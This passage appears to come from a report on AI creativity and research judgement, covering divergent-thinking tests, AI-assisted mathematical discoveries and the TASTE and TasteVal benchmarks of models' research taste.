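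Some of the strongest models did well on this test, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, partly because it avoided answers that might be false. Claude Opus 4.7 also did poorly, which Wadhwa and colleagues attribute to the model choosing how long to think and stopping too soon. More thinking helped GPT-5-mini a lot but barely helped gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. These differences could reflect how each model uses its thinking or how cautious it is, as well as its general ability to think divergently.

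CREATE measures variety within a single answer and requires a lot of factual knowledge, which probably favours larger models. When Wadhwa and colleagues compared answers across models, most of the strong connections closely resembled ones another model had found, but a few were unusual and came from only one model. Different hosted models also settled on different solutions on ModeBench, so asking several models can still be worthwhile.

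### Discoveries that can be checked

Models trained for verifiable answers have made major progress on open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, so its model was doing more than searching for counterexamples.

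A proof can also require an unusual idea. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique that replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as possible, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". This kind of originality counts against the idea that training on right answers leaves a model able to follow only the most familiar approach. It doesn't show high sample diversity, since the model might find the same proof every time.

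These results also depend on being able to discard failures. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. Mathematicians can check proofs, so they can use the successes and ignore the rest. A computer had verified complete proofs for 42% of the results. A model that produced 4,000 research proposals, 9% of them excellent, would be much less useful unless someone could find the good ones.

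### Choices that have no checker

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do that kind of selection. Ten researchers scored AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one, and a model has to pick the preferred proposal. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Other researchers' scores agreed with the preferred choice about 77% of the time.

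These differences compound when a judge has to choose among many proposals. Suppose one of 16 proposals is excellent and a judge chooses a winner by knockout, which takes four rounds. If each comparison is independent and as reliable as on TASTE, the excellent proposal wins 13% of the time with a judge that is right 60% of the time, and 35% of the time with one that is right 77% of the time. It would win 6% of the time if the winner were chosen at random, and every time with a perfect checker.

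TASTE is a convergent test in form, because each pair has one expected answer. In Cropley's terms, it measures how well a model evaluates ideas, which creative work also requires. A model that does badly on it may still be able to produce varied proposals. Unlike in mathematics, the expected answer comes from expert opinion, and the experts often disagreed. Their initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion among those who felt strongly confident, and reached 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in scores.

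More thinking raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60%, but no other model tested at different effort levels improved consistently. Some errors came from simple biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original prompt, despite instructions not to.

The test conditions may have lowered the scores of both the researchers and Fable 5. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. All the other models in the study, including later ones such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, scored close to chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test can't reliably rank models with scores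 this close.

Models do much better at research decisions when experiments give them feedback. *TasteVal* (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research problems. Each model chose experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent did the programming. With a budget of 40 hours on an AI chip, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the experts. The models' compute efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that.

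Both benchmarks concern "research taste", but a model in *TasteVal* can see whether its last experiment worked and adjust the next one. The solutions were also easy to verify, and the models mostly made progress through modest optimisation, with few new ideas. Someone else chose the problems, so the test doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would pick ones worth working on.
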